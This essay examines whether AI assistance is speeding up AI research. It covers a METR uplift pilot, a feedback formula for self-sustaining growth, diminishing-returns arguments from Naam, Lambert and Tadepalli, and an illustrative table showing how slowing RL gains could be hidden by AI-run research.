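METR has started to test the effect on researchers directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

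Random assignment avoids a problem with staff surveys, where the people who gain most from AI may also use it most. Measuring active working time is also useful, because an agent can run while its user does something else. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps relative to using no AI.

Anthropic released Fable 5 about four months after Opus 4.6. If researchers' speed rose by a further factor of 1.8 every four months, it would rise nearly sixfold in a year, which is the kind of growth Cotra's argument requires. But this was one pilot with one task, and running time is easy to measure. The pilot doesn't show whether the models helped researchers choose what to work on, and Newsroom America reported that in METR's other November tests, the models were still weak at research judgment.

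### Do the returns diminish?

Even if the pace of progress doubles, it may not keep accelerating. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September before METR's assessment, argued that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but thinks that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace.

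A simple formula shows what this means for growth. Let g₀ be the growth rate without help from AI, and let r be the extra growth that each unit of growth feeds back through better AI researchers. Once the feedback has settled,

g = g₀ / (1 − r)

If r is below one, AI raises the growth rate but can't keep raising it, and the process sustains itself only when r reaches one. Naam estimates that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make growth 11% to 25% faster. METR's central estimate of the increase due to AI alone is 72%, which would require an r of about 0.42.

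The two assessments therefore differ on how strong the feedback is now, but in both it is too weak for runaway growth. METR's larger figure is compatible with diminishing returns. The value of r could also change, because agents may take over more research tasks as they improve, while the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to keep weakening the self-improvement loop. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. Adding agents also produces more repeated work.

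Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. That would be a slowdown on METR's measure if progress were linear in hours, but probably not if it were linear in ECI points. Lambert's March essay predates the models that METR considered in its assessment, but the problem of combining many goals resembles the weakness in judgment that METR still found in November.

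*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to estimate whether the loop could sustain itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of people. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If capability lags, people have to do the remaining tasks, which delays the rest. If efficiency lags, companies have to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

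For each, Tadepalli estimates a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above one means each gain more than offsets the extra effort needed for the next. The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research tasks vary in length.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
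| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The slower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating. In simulations covering the uncertainty in every input, progress kept accelerating 49% of the time, and efficiency had the lower return 80% of the time. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% reflects gaps in the data more than it forecasts the future.

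If the shift to RL halved the measured growth rate of time horizons and nothing else in the table changed, the capability return would fall to about 1.7, still above both one and the return on efficiency. So slower growth on METR's benchmark would not necessarily stop AI from accelerating its own development. But the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, which could hold back progress even if both returns were high.

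In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's assessment rules out some strong versions of the compute objection, because more labour could not have doubled the pace if experiments were a severe bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

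### How a slowdown could stay hidden

METR's benchmark tests finished models, so its results reflect the combined effect of everything companies do to improve them. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow once RL took up a large share of compute. That forecast could be right about RL but wrong about the overall trend if RL is contributing less than before and AI-run research is making up the difference.

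The next table gives an invented example, with growth measured in doublings of the horizon per year. RL's contribution falls to a third because RL compute can no longer grow faster than total compute. In the last column, AI doubles the rate at which researchers find better methods and data.

| Source of growth | Before | RL slows | RL slows and AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|---|
| More RL compute | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
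| More of other compute | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Better methods and data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

The first and last columns would look identical on METR's chart. AI-run research would exactly offset the slowdown from RL only by coincidence, but the chart is too imprecise to reveal a small difference. If AI-run research added 0.3 doublings a year more or less than RL lost, the doubling time would be 3.3 or 4 months, respectively. Both are well within the range that a change of task suite can produce.

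Anthropic's data could also mask a slowdown of this kind. METR's 1.9-fold speed-up combines all sources of progress, so if RL was adding less than in 2025, the other sources must have sped up by more than the total. Or RL may not have slowed at all. Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration came from RL making progress easier, rather than from a larger research effort.

The two sources also overlap. An AI agent that finds a better way to run RL or helps build environments raises the return on RL compute. On a chart of scores against compute, the gain would appear to come from RL, even though AI-run research caused it.

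AI's help with research could hide a slowdown only while that help kept growing. If Cotra is right that each new idea takes more work to find, a constant tenfold gain in labour would not sustain the faster pace. OpenAI's task success rates suggest that agents have been improving quickly enough to provide some of the further gain needed.

The improvement in AI agents depends partly on RL, through which they learned much of the coding and debugging they now do in research. If RL began to yield less, agents would improve more slowly, so their help to researchers would also grow more slowly. The effect on the time horizon would come later, because a new agent can only help with models that aren't finished yet.
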